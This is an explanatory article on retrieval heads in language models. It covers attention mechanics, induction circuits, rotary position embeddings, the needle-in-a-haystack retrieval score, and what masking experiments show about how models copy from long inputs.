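# Retrieval Heads in Language Models: Copying from Long Contexts and the Link to Induction Heads

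## What are attention heads, induction heads and rotary position embeddings?

Retrieval heads are a small set of components inside a language model that copy a needed passage from a long input into the model's output. If someone pastes a two-hundred-page contract into a chatbot and asks for the notice period, the answer is a few words out of perhaps a hundred thousand, and retrieval heads appear to do much of the copying. Wu and colleagues named them in 2024, after finding them in models of the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They closely resemble induction heads, an older and better understood component that continues a sequence that has already appeared once in the text. Whether the two are the same thing working over different distances is still partly open. Understanding that question requires some idea of how attention works and how a model represents the distance between two words.

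### Inside an attention head

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds another vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

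Only attention layers move information between tokens; the other layers, called MLPs, process each token separately. An attention layer contains many heads that run in parallel, each working in a small subspace of the residual stream, often with 64 or 128 dimensions. A head computes its output in four steps.

1. It multiplies the residual-stream vector x at each position by three learned matrices. The results are a query (q = W_Q x), a key (k = W_K x) and a value (v = W_V x).
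2. It scores the current position m against every position n up to and including m, by taking the dot product of the query at m with the key at n. The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. In the usual formula, which *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) sets out, the head then divides by √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Positions after m get a score of minus infinity, so the model cannot use text that lies ahead.
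3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights are positive and add up to one. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first token about 94% of the weight.
4. It adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position m.

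When researchers say that a head "attends to" a token, they mean only that it puts most of its weight on that token.

Elhage and colleagues showed that this procedure separates into two parts. The query and key matrices form the matching half of the head, or QK circuit, which determines the attention weights. The value and output matrices form the writing half, or OV circuit, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream given those weights. The halves share no parameters, and researchers can study them separately by recording all the attention weights in one run of a model and holding them fixed in a second. In a model with only attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

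A head copies if attending to a token raises the probability of that same token coming next. Copying is a property of the writing half, and it is very common. In a one-layer model with twelve heads, Elhage and colleagues counted ten as significantly copying, using a summary of the writing half's eigenvalues that they consider good evidence rather than proof. Copying therefore does little to distinguish one kind of head from another, and the interesting differences are in the matching half.

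### The induction circuit

If a text contains the tokens A B and, much later, A again, B is a sensible guess for the next token. A head in the first layer cannot make this prediction in general, because its score for B depends only on B and the current token A. B's key does not yet contain information about which token came before B. Such a head can learn from training data that B is a plausible token to copy after A, for particular As and Bs, but it cannot learn the rule for tokens that never appeared together in training.

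Two heads in different layers can do it, and Elhage and colleagues worked out how, in models with two attention layers and nothing else.

- In the first layer, a previous-token head at B's position attends to the token just before, which is A. Its writing half adds a copy of A's identity to B's residual stream, in a subspace of its own. B now carries a mark that amounts to "preceded by A".
- In the second layer, at the second A, the induction head computes a query that encodes A. Its keys come from the subspace that holds the marks, so the key at B's position also encodes A. Query and key match, and most of the weight goes to B.
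- The induction head's writing half copies B, and the probability of B as the next token goes up.

The circuit works because the key sits one position after the token it describes. If the model outputs B, the same circuit then finds the token that followed the earlier B, and by repeating this step two heads can reproduce a whole passage. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction head puts its attention weight on the first token of the text, where it has almost no effect.

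To test whether this behaviour held beyond a few examples, Elhage and colleagues fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of language doesn't help there, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. Redwood Research, a safety research group, later replicated the circuit with a stricter test, which Adam Scherlis describes in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The Redwood team replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this avoided. For the first head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference, so the head does almost exactly what the theory claims. For the induction head, a rule of "attend to B after A B … A, otherwise to the first token" recovered about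 65%. Letting the rule match two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%, which still left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, even in a toy model.

Olsson and colleagues went on to argue that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's improvement at predicting tokens later in a text. They tracked 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form at the same time as a sudden jump in this ability, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. They supported the claim in small attention-only models by removing the heads, but had mostly correlations for large models and rated the evidence there as weaker. They also found induction heads that matched loosely, for instance pairing a word with its translation in another language.

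### The prefix-matching score

Large models have MLP layers and dozens of attention layers, and nobody can work out a circuit from their weights the way Elhage and colleagues did with the toy models. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour. An induction head is any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated and raises the probability of the token it attends to.

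The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends from a token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. The test text is a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeated four times after a start-of-sequence token. The score is the average attention weight from each position m in the later copies to positions m − 25r + 1, where r is the number of copies back, averaged again over ten such texts.

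The "+ 1" is easy to get wrong. In the sequence A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B, the token after the first A. Olsson and colleagues describe this correctly in their introduction, but their formal definition has the head attending to tokens "that were followed by the current" token, which would be whatever came before the first A. An echo head finds the same match but attends to the earlier A itself, so copying from there would produce A again.

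Two features of the recipe matter when comparing induction heads with retrieval heads. First, scores depend on the details of the implementation. Read literally, the recipe averages over every earlier copy, and a token in the fourth copy has to split its attention among three correct targets, so even a perfect head would score only 0.5 overall. A threshold from one implementation may not work for another. Second, the recipe tests only short distances. With 25-token sequences, the correct target lies 24, 49 or 74 tokens back, so a high score is good evidence that a head can match over a few dozen tokens, but not that it can do so over fifty thousand.

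Olsson and colleagues measure the second property with a separate copying score, which is based on how far the head's output favours the attended token over the others in the sequence. They found that the two properties usually occur together, but that a few heads in models with more than 16 layers have good prefix matching and negative copying scores. These heads lower the probability of the token they attend to, so by definition they are not induction heads. In models of 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads are in the first half of the layers.

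### A head that behaves like one, and the circuit

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, argues that a high prefix-matching score in a large model does not show that a head works through a previous-token head, as induction heads do in toy models. This seems right, because a head that forms part of the two-head circuit will pass the behavioural test, but other heads might pass it too.

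The two-head circuit is only the simplest way to get the behaviour. A head can also match on longer prefixes, or use several earlier heads in combination. Repeated random tokens are also very strange text. A head might do something quite different on ordinary prose and fall back on induction when random tokens leave it nothing else to work with. The post gives an example from work on how a GPT-2 model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Two heads that researchers call name movers, which copy "Mary" to the end, and two they call induction heads all rank in the top tenth on both the prefix-matching and copying scores. But the two pairs do different jobs, and the output of the induction heads feeds the name movers through a further set of heads. The post's author also reports that the test misses some heads in GPT-2 small, which depend heavily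 on distant context but score low on the induction measures.

Heads identified by their behaviour still matter. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova removed a small number of induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to chance. This is evidence of what the heads contribute in real models, but not of how they are built. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the original work, uses "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for the behaviour, a convention worth following.

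### Rotary position embeddings

A previous-token head can work only if the attention calculation includes information about position. The dot product between a query and a key depends on what the two vectors contain. If they reflect only the tokens, the head can't distinguish the token one place back from an identical token a thousand places back.

Most of the models in the retrieval-head literature use rotary position embedding (RoPE). *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2025) lists Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Falcon and PaLM among the model families that use it. RoPE is designed so that the product of a query and a key depends only on the two vectors and their relative position (EleutherAI, *Rotary Embeddings*).

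RoPE gets there by rotation. Take a head whose queries and keys have d dimensions and group the dimensions into d/2 pairs, numbered i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each pair is a point in a plane. At position m, RoPE rotates pair i by the angle

m · b^(−2i/d)

where b is a constant called the base, classically 10,000. In a head with 128 dimensions, the first pair turns by one radian per token and the last by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian, so the early pairs spin quickly and the late ones barely move over hundreds of tokens. (Some papers number the pairs from 1, which shifts every speed by one step and changes nothing of substance.)

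Write R_m for the whole set of rotations at position m. The score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n, before the division by √d, is then

(R_m q) · (R_n k) = qᵀ R_mᵀ R_n k

= qᵀ R_(n−m) k

The first line is the definition of a dot product. The second holds because transposing a rotation reverses it, and turning back by m steps and then forward by n steps is the same as turning by n − m steps. The result therefore depends on m and n only through the distance between them. Each pair of dimensions contributes the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and that angle changes with distance at the pair's own speed. In a fast pair, two vectors that line up at distance zero will point in nearly opposite directions at a distance of three tokens and nearly line up again at six.

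RoPE rotates queries and keys, which changes the angle between them but not their lengths. It doesn't rotate the values, and *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full calculation. Distance can therefore change where a head attends, but it has no direct effect on what the head copies from there.

Elhage and colleagues note that models which store position in the residual stream have a second route to induction, in which one head finds the position of the earlier A and another uses that position, shifted by one, to attend to B. Models with RoPE lack this route because RoPE does not write position into the residual stream. The route that Elhage and colleagues describe through a previous-token head still works with RoPE, although their own toy models did not use RoPE.

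Previous-token heads do exist in RoPE models. Cheng and colleagues studied heads in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B whose attention concentrates at a fixed distance back, whatever the text, even when the input is random tokens. A distance of one gives a previous-token head, and in Qwen they also found heads with fixed distances above 500. They suggest that the queries and keys in these heads are nearly identical for every token before rotation, so the rotation alone determines the score. The fast and medium pairs add up to a peak at one particular distance, and the slow pairs contribute little. A head that copies from a long text must do almost the opposite, finding a match by content at a distance that can't be predicted.

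### Long inputs and the needle test

With RoPE, position affects the score between two tokens only through the distance between them. A longer input can still make copying harder at the same distance, because softmax divides a fixed total of attention weight among all the tokens in the input. If one token scores 10 points above all the others, and the others tie, it gets about 96% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens and about 18% in a text of 100,000. Real scores are much less regular than this. A head that copies accurately from a short text may well fail on a long one, even though its parameters are the same.

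In 2023 Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test, a simple measure of how well models handle long inputs. The tester hides a short passage, the needle, in a long unrelated text, the haystack, and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. Repeating this with haystacks of different lengths and the needle at different depths gives a grid of successes and failures. Chiang and Yogatama cite Kamradt's test among several studies that found models less effective on longer inputs. The test is a crude measure of reading comprehension, because the needle is out of place in its surroundings and the answer takes no reasoning. But this simplicity helps in studying copying, because the experimenter knows which tokens the model should reproduce and where they are, and so can check which heads attend to the right place as the model generates each token. The retrieval score of Wu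 and colleagues counts how often a head does so.

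## What are retrieval heads, and how were they found?

A model that passes a needle test has moved a few words across thousands of irrelevant tokens, and only its attention heads can have moved them. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads responsible. They drew on CopyNet, a pre-transformer design that used a single attention head to copy words from a network's input to its output, and on induction heads, which do something similar inside a language model. They guessed that some heads might copy a passage only when a question calls for it, and devised the retrieval score to find them.

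The paper appeared as a preprint in April 2024, and a revised version appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Both versions use the same procedure, but a few numbers differ.

### Scoring one head on one needle

One of the needles is a tip for visitors to San Francisco, which recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park above everything else in the city. Wu and colleagues chose questions that the haystack doesn't answer, and checked by hand that the model couldn't answer them from what it had learned in training. Otherwise the model might produce the right words from memory, without the heads copying them from the needle.

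The model answers by always taking the most probable next token. At each step the detector notes, for every head, the position with the largest attention weight. If the model is about to write the token w, a head counts as copying w when it meets two conditions:

- **Token inclusion:** w is one of the tokens in the needle.
- **Maximal attention:** the position with the largest weight lies inside the needle, and the token at that position is w.

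Any head that meets the maximal-attention condition also meets the token-inclusion condition, so only maximal attention needs to be checked. The head must attend most strongly to the needle token that the model is about to write. When the model has just written "Dolores" and the next token is "Park", attention to "Park" counts and attention to "Dolores" does not.

The retrieval score of head h on one test is

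|g_h| / |k|

where g_h is the set of needle tokens that the head copied and |k| is the number of tokens in the needle. Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", with each word as one token, which makes ten. Suppose also that the model recites it perfectly while one head attends as follows.

| Token the model writes | Where the head's strongest attention falls | Copied? |
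|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | yes |
| a | the "a" before "sandwich" | yes |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
| in | the first token of the whole text | no |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | yes |
| Park | "Park" in the needle | yes |
| on | an "on" somewhere in the haystack | no |
| a | the "a" before "sandwich" | yes |
| sunny | "day" in the needle | no |
| day | "day" in the needle | yes |

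The head copied seven tokens out of ten, so its score is 0.7. The eighth row shows a quirk of the rule. The head attended to the wrong "a", but the token matches and the position is inside the needle, so it counts. (If g_h were literally a set, the two copies of "a" would also collapse into one. Later researchers who reuse the score count steps, which avoids the problem.)

The score depends only on which token gets the most attention weight. A head that puts 6% of its weight on the right token and less on every other token gets full credit, while a head that puts 45% on the right token and 50% on the first token of the text gets none. Cases like the second may be common, because heads often put most of their weight on the first token when no other token is relevant.

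The score also doesn't measure what a head writes to the residual stream, so a head could attend to the right token every time and still write something useless. To address this, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) introduces an alternative detector that scores a head by how far its output pushes the model towards the answer.

### Six hundred tests and a threshold

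A single test is weak evidence about a head, so Wu and colleagues built three sets, each with a question, a needle and a haystack. They ran each set at 20 text lengths spread evenly between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and at each length they placed the needle at 10 depths from the start of the text to the end. This gave 600 tests per model (3 × 20 × 10), and a head's final score is its average over all of them.

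Far fewer tests may be enough to find the strongest heads. Wu and colleagues plotted the ranking of the top heads in one Llama model as the tests accumulated, and the ranks changed a lot at first, then mostly settled. In a separate check on Mistral 7B, going from 10 needles to 100 didn't change the results. In the paper's public code, *Retrieval Head*, nightdessert (2024) advises users without large graphics cards to stop at 5,000 tokens.

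Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, followed that advice when running the same script on newer models. The shortcut is reasonable for ranking the top heads, but it means a head can be called a "retrieval head" without anyone having checked that it copies across tens of thousands of tokens.

It is less clear how the detector handles tests that the model fails. If the model writes something other than the needle, no head can copy needle tokens, and every head scores close to zero on that test. Gema and colleagues keep only the tests in which the model's answer contains more than half the words of the correct one (a ROUGE-1 recall above 0.5), and they attribute this filter to Wu and colleagues. Neither version of Wu and colleagues' paper mentions this filter when describing the detector, although the public code requires a package for computing ROUGE scores.

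The filter would matter most for a model like the original Llama-2-7B, which has a context of only 4,000 tokens and is unlikely to find a needle in 50,000. Its failures on long texts would otherwise lower the score of every head. The filter would limit the score to tests the model can pass, which would mostly be the short ones.

Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1. This is far above chance, since a head that attended to random positions in a 10,000-token text would land on the right one about once in 10,000 steps. They describe the threshold as copying in at least 10% of the tests, but a head can average 0.1 by copying the whole needle in 60 of the 600 tests or by copying a tenth of it in every test.

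Later researchers have used different thresholds. Ma and Okazaki kept 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it to 0.05 for the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models after pilot experiments. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the 600-test design in five languages with a threshold of 0.01, which they attribute to Wu and colleagues even though the original paper gives 0.1. They counted 183 retrieval heads out of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, 203 out of 784 in Qwen2.5-7B and 212 out of 1,024 in Phi-3.5-mini, or between 18% and 26% of all heads. These totals include any head that passed in at least one language, so the figures for English alone would be lower. Even so, a count of retrieval heads doesn't mean much without the threshold. The count also depends on the length of the test texts. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval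 Heads?* (2026), a simplified version of the detector found between 81 and 95 heads in an OLMo model, depending on the set of text lengths.

### Eleven models, and how few of their heads copy

Wu and colleagues studied eleven models from four families. In the model names, "7B" means seven billion parameters, and "80K" means a context of 80,000 tokens.

| Family | Base model | Variants, and how they differ from the base |
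|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K (further pretraining for a longer context); Llama-2-13B-64K (larger, with a longer context) |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (tuning to follow instructions); Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 (a mixture of experts) |
| Yi | Yi-6B | Yi-6B-200K (further pretraining for a longer context); Yi-34B-200K (larger, with a longer context) |
| Qwen | Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat (tuning for chat) |

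A mixture of experts is a model with several alternative MLPs in each layer, only some of which it uses for each token. The models tested first are old and small by current standards, but researchers have since used the detector to find retrieval heads in newer ones, including Llama-3.1, Qwen3, Phi-4-mini and Olmo-3. All of these models have public parameters. The detector needs the attention weights, so outside researchers can't run it on closed models.

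In every model, most heads do little or no copying. Between 45% and 73% of heads had a retrieval score of zero, and another 25% to 52% scored above zero but no higher than 0.1. The remaining 3% to 6% passed the 0.1 threshold. That is 31 to 61 heads in a model with 1,024. By these figures, the abstract's "less than 5%" is a slight understatement.

Wu and colleagues also caution that sparsity may depend on the task. Needle tests require only copying, whereas earlier work they cite on general chat found only about 50% sparsity. The 3% to 6% figure is therefore the share of heads that copy, and the remaining heads may well matter for the model's other tasks.

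The published figures for how many heads copy most of the needle are inconsistent. The main text of the ICLR version reports that between 0.1% and 0.8% of heads score above 0.5. In the first version, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) published under the same title, a figure caption puts the share at less than 5%. The ICLR version of that caption changes this to fewer than 1% in all models, but also gives about "(2.6 + 0.6)%" as the share of heads scoring above 0.5 in Llama-2-7B-80K. That total, 3.2%, contradicts both the first half of the caption and the main text.

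Readers can use the public code to check one model, Llama-2-7B-80K. nightdessert lists that model's ten strongest heads with their average scores, writing each head as its layer followed by its number within the layer.

| Head | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
| 16-19 | 0.94 |
| 11-15 | 0.92 |
| 8-26 | 0.80 |
| 6-9 | 0.62 |
| 7-12 | 0.61 |
| 17-22 | 0.56 |
| 11-2 | 0.46 |
| 6-16 | 0.44 |
| 19-15 | 0.42 |
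| 21-30 | 0.40 |

Six heads score above 0.5, which is 0.6% of the model's 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32). This matches the main text of the ICLR version and the smaller number in the caption. The 2.6% is probably the share of heads scoring between 0.1 and 0.5, included by mistake. If so, the total above 0.1 is 3.2%, or about 33 heads, which also fits the 3% to 6% range.

The scores fall steeply down the list. The top two heads copy more than nine in ten needle tokens on average, and the tenth copies four in ten. Masking the top-scoring heads damages needle performance far more than masking random ones, so the ranking identifies heads that matter for retrieval.

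### Which heads are active, and when

Because the retrieval score is an average, it can't distinguish a head that often copies a little from one that occasionally copies a lot. Wu and colleagues therefore also define activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one needle token. A head with a high activation frequency and a low retrieval score often copies something, but only some of the words. In the San Francisco needle, for example, some heads were active across the whole sentence, while others copied only "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores park".

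By this measure, 12 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K and 36 in Yi-6B-200K were active in every context tested. (Wu and colleagues gave 13 for Llama in the introduction to the first version, but 12 in the abstract and body.) A head needs to copy only one token per test to count as always active. Wu and colleagues describe the 12 Llama heads as the model's strongest, and the tenth strongest scores 0.40, so at least some always-active heads miss more than half of the needle. The 600 contexts were also less varied than their number suggests, because they reused three needles at different context lengths and depths.

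In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the two copy conditions at each step of the model's answer, scoring every head one if it copied and zero if it didn't, without averaging. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, with a standard deviation of nearly 8, and 238 of 1,024 heads copied at least once over all steps. In Qwen3-8B, about 20 heads copied per step, and 415 of 1,152 copied at least once.

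Lin and colleagues then compared the heads active at each step with the 20 highest-scoring heads overall. They used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. For Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.35. The similarity between the heads active at consecutive steps was lower, at 0.28, so many of the heads copying "Dolores" are no longer copying when the model reaches "Park".

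Some of this variation may come from the all-or-nothing rule, since a small shift in attention weight between two positions can turn a hit into a miss even when the head's behaviour barely changes. But 238 heads is many more than 20, which suggests that a fixed list of retrieval heads summarises average behaviour. This is compatible with the results of Wu and colleagues, who also found many heads with low but nonzero scores. Those heads would be expected to copy occasionally.

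Which heads pass also depends on the language of the test. Patel and colleagues translated the needles into German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans and hid them in Wikipedia text in the same language. In each model, 42% to 58% of the retrieval heads they found passed in all five languages, including English. In Phi-3.5-mini, about a fifth passed only in English. They used the low cut-off of 0.01, which probably lets in many heads that copy only occasionally, so the strongest heads may overlap more across languages.

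### The same heads in a model's descendants

Wu and colleagues also asked where retrieval heads come from. They paired each head in one model with the head at the same layer and number in another, and computed the correlation between their scores. The correlation is near 1 if the same heads score high in both models, and near 0 if the scores in the two models are unrelated.

| Pair of models | What changed | Correlation |
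|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-80K | further pretraining for a longer context | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | tuning for chat | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | conversion to a mixture of experts | 0.91 |
| Any two models from different families | separate training | −0.02 to 0.04 |

(The authors call these Spearman correlations in one sentence and Pearson correlations in the next. Spearman compares ranks and Pearson compares the scores themselves, but the gap between 0.84 and 0.04 is too large for the choice to matter.)

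The high correlations are good evidence that retrieval heads form during the original pretraining and that later training mostly doesn't change which heads they are. The Llama pair is the most interesting because it suggests that a model trained only on short texts already has the heads it will use on long ones.

The Mixtral result also depends on the assumption that Mixtral was made by sparse upcycling, a method that builds a mixture of experts from the weights of an ordinary model. Mistral AI, the company behind both models, didn't say how it made Mixtral, but Wu and colleagues write that it "presumably" used this method. The correlation of 0.91 supports the assumption, because separately trained models wouldn't be expected to have retrieval heads at the same addresses, and such a high correlation is hard to explain unless Mixtral started from the weights of a Mistral model.

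### What "universal" means

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so the near-zero correlations between families are not evidence that Llama and Qwen have learned to retrieve in different ways. Wu and colleagues take the correlations to reflect the models' "distinct pretraining methods", which might suggest such a difference.

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping head 3 and head 17 of a layer, with each head's query, key, value and output matrices moved together, leaves the layer's function unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) includes a short proof. Which head ends up as number 19 in layer 16 depends on the parameters' random initial values. So two model families could have retrieval heads that work identically, even if the correlation between their score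 maps is close to zero.

Layers do have a meaningful order, so a tendency for retrieval heads to sit at a certain depth could show up in the correlation. But the effect would be small, because only a few of the 32 or more heads in each layer are retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues also don't explain how they matched heads between models of different sizes. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads and Qwen1.5-14B has 1,600, so most heads in one have no obvious counterpart in the other.

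A variant inherits its base model's parameters, including the head numbering, so this problem doesn't arise when comparing the two. This is why only the high correlations are informative.

Models that share a brand name can also have different top retrieval heads. Llama 3.1 has the same developer as Llama 2 but comes from a new training run. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) lists the top eight retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, beginning with 15-30, 27-7 and 8-1. None of the eight is among the top ten of Llama-2-7B-80K, although both models have 32 layers of 32 heads.

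"Universal" in the paper therefore means that every model studied has a small set of heads that pass the detector. It doesn't imply that the sets correspond across models. Some such heads were almost bound to exist, because all the models could do the needle test at some length, and a model can recite a passage it has never seen only if some head attends to it. But the copying could have been spread over many more heads, and the proportion could have varied more across the four families. In newer models, Ma and Okazaki found retrieval scores less concentrated in some than in others.

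A proper test of whether different models learn the same heads would match heads by what they do, not by their layer and head number. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this for small models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, though not for retrieval heads. They trained up to 50 copies of each model design from scratch on the same data, with different random starting values. For each head in one copy, they looked in the same layer of another copy for the head with the most similar attention weights on a fixed set of prompts.

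In a model with eight layers, the average similarity of these best matches was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.7 in the fifth, and it fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. So two training runs of the same design don't produce quite the same heads, especially in the middle layers, where many of Llama 2's retrieval heads are. These figures may not apply to large models and long texts, since the largest model in the study was the size of GPT-2 small.

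Previous-token heads are a more encouraging comparison. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that they appeared on a very consistent schedule when the same small model was trained from different random starting values. But the layers in which they formed varied considerably between runs, and even more between models of different designs.

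## Does a model need its retrieval heads to copy from a long text?

The retrieval score does not measure what a head writes, so a high score does not show that the model depends on the head. To check, researchers remove the head's contribution and run the test again, which they call masking, ablation or knockout. If the retrieval heads matter, the model should stop finding the needle without them but still find it when researchers remove the same number of other heads instead.

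### Removing heads from the top of the list

Wu and colleagues removed heads from Llama-2-7B-80K, Mixtral and Yi-6B-200K in order of retrieval score, strongest first, and tested the models on needles that had not been used to detect the heads. On texts of up to 100,000 tokens, the Llama model's needle score averaged 63.6 without its top 20 retrieval heads (2% of all its heads) and 94.7 without 20 random heads.

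The scores of all three models fell below 50 with about 50 heads removed (50 in the 2024 version of the paper, more than 50 in the ICLR version). Only about 33 heads in the Llama model pass the 0.1 threshold, so the 50 removed heads include some that aren't retrieval heads by Wu and colleagues' definition.

The decline is gradual, and the errors change as it goes on. Wu and colleagues describe three types.

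- The model retrieves part of the needle. It answers "Go to Dolores park on a sunny day" and leaves out the sandwich. These errors typically begin when the masking removes heads that score above 0.4, of which the Llama model has about nine.
- The model invents an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. In these cases the retrieval heads attend mainly to the first tokens of the text. Inventions become more common as more heads go.
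- The model copies an irrelevant passage from the haystack. This also happens in undamaged models, when the retrieval heads attend to the wrong place.

Evidence also comes from intact models. Wu and colleagues found that when such a model fails a needle test and invents an answer, its retrieval heads are only partly active or not active at all. This is a correlation, but it avoids the side effects of removing parts of the model.

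In an appendix, Wu and colleagues report the same pattern for Jamba, a model that combines attention layers with state-space layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text and can't look back at individual tokens. Removing Jamba's retrieval heads lowered its needle score much more than removing random heads. In 2024, Wu and colleagues knew of no pure state-space model that could pass the needle test, and they suggested that full attention might be necessary for long-context retrieval.

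That suggestion has not held up for simple needle tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Mamba2, a state-space model without attention layers, scored 100% on one such test at 8,000 tokens after training on texts of 4,000 tokens. On a harder recall benchmark, the best linear model of this kind scored 44.8, while a transformer-based model of the same size scored 55.3. So a network can pass an easy needle test without retrieval heads, and the masking results apply to transformers that have learned to copy with them.

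### Question answering and arithmetic

A needle test closely resembles the task that defines retrieval heads, so masking is most likely to hurt performance there. Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on other tasks. For one, they took paragraphs from news articles so recent that the model could not have seen them in training, and had GPT-4 write a question and answer for each. They scored the model's answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. They also ran GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and asked the model to reason step by step (chain of thought) before answering.

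| Task | Nothing removed | 50 retrieval heads | 100 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions (F1) | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought (% correct) | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| MMLU, chain of thought (% correct) | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |

The news result is the clearest. Wu and colleagues describe the losses as "9.2% and 23.1%", but these are F1 points, measured against the scores after removing random heads (56.7 − 47.5 and 55.4 − 32.3). Against the intact model, the losses are 8.2 and 23.4 points. The choice of baseline makes little difference because removing random heads barely changed F1.

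Comparing against random heads makes a large difference on GSM8K. When Wu and colleagues removed 100 random non-retrieval heads, roughly a tenth of the model's heads, accuracy fell from 45.1 to 21.3. Removing 100 retrieval heads lowered it to 2.0. The gap between the two conditions is a better estimate of the damage specific to retrieval heads than the total fall in accuracy. That gap is 19.3 points at 100 heads and 12.3 at 50, compared with total falls of 43.1 and 23.0. The results still support a weaker version of the claim that step-by-step reasoning relies on retrieval heads.

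The random control is also likely to be noisy. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K performance by about 6% on average, with a standard deviation nearly as large. Removing five heads that its method identified as important for GSM8K lowered performance by about 41%. Mistral may also have a few heads that matter this much for maths. If it has five, a random draw of 100 of its 1,024 heads has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Wu and colleagues report one figure per condition, and another random draw could have given a rather different result.

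Wu and colleagues contrast these results with the same tasks done without reasoning steps, where masking had little effect. On GSM8K, accuracy without chain of thought was between 1.8 and 2.8 in every condition, including the intact model, so masking could barely have lowered it. The MMLU comparison is more informative, since accuracy without chain of thought started at 57.0 and stayed at or above 54.0. A third task, MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, doesn't fit the pattern well. Its chain-of-thought scores stayed between 9.3 and 14.2 whichever heads they masked.

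The worked examples also suggest that the damage goes beyond copying. In one problem, a customer buys three pairs each of shorts at $16.50, trousers at $22.50 and shoes at $42. With its top 100 retrieval heads masked, the model used $22 for the trousers and left out the shoes, which look like failures to read the question. But it also made an arithmetic error: it copied the price of the shorts correctly, then calculated 3 × $16.50 as $59.10 instead of $49.50. Wu and colleagues write that masking affects factual accuracy and not fluency, and their "go to the beach" example supports this. With 100 heads masked, though, the model's prose also suffered, and its paraphrase of a sentence about a forest included the phrase "murmurous shapes say colossal tales".

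*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports a better-controlled version of the reasoning experiment, on Qwen and Gemma models that count or look up items in long texts. The random heads come from the same layers as the retrieval heads, a control that Wu and colleagues don't report using. Removing the retrieval heads while the model wrote out its reasoning impaired its choice of the next item more than removing the random heads did. This supports the idea that a model uses retrieval heads to look things up as it reasons, at least when the reasoning is mostly looking things up.

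### A random code in OLMo and Qwen

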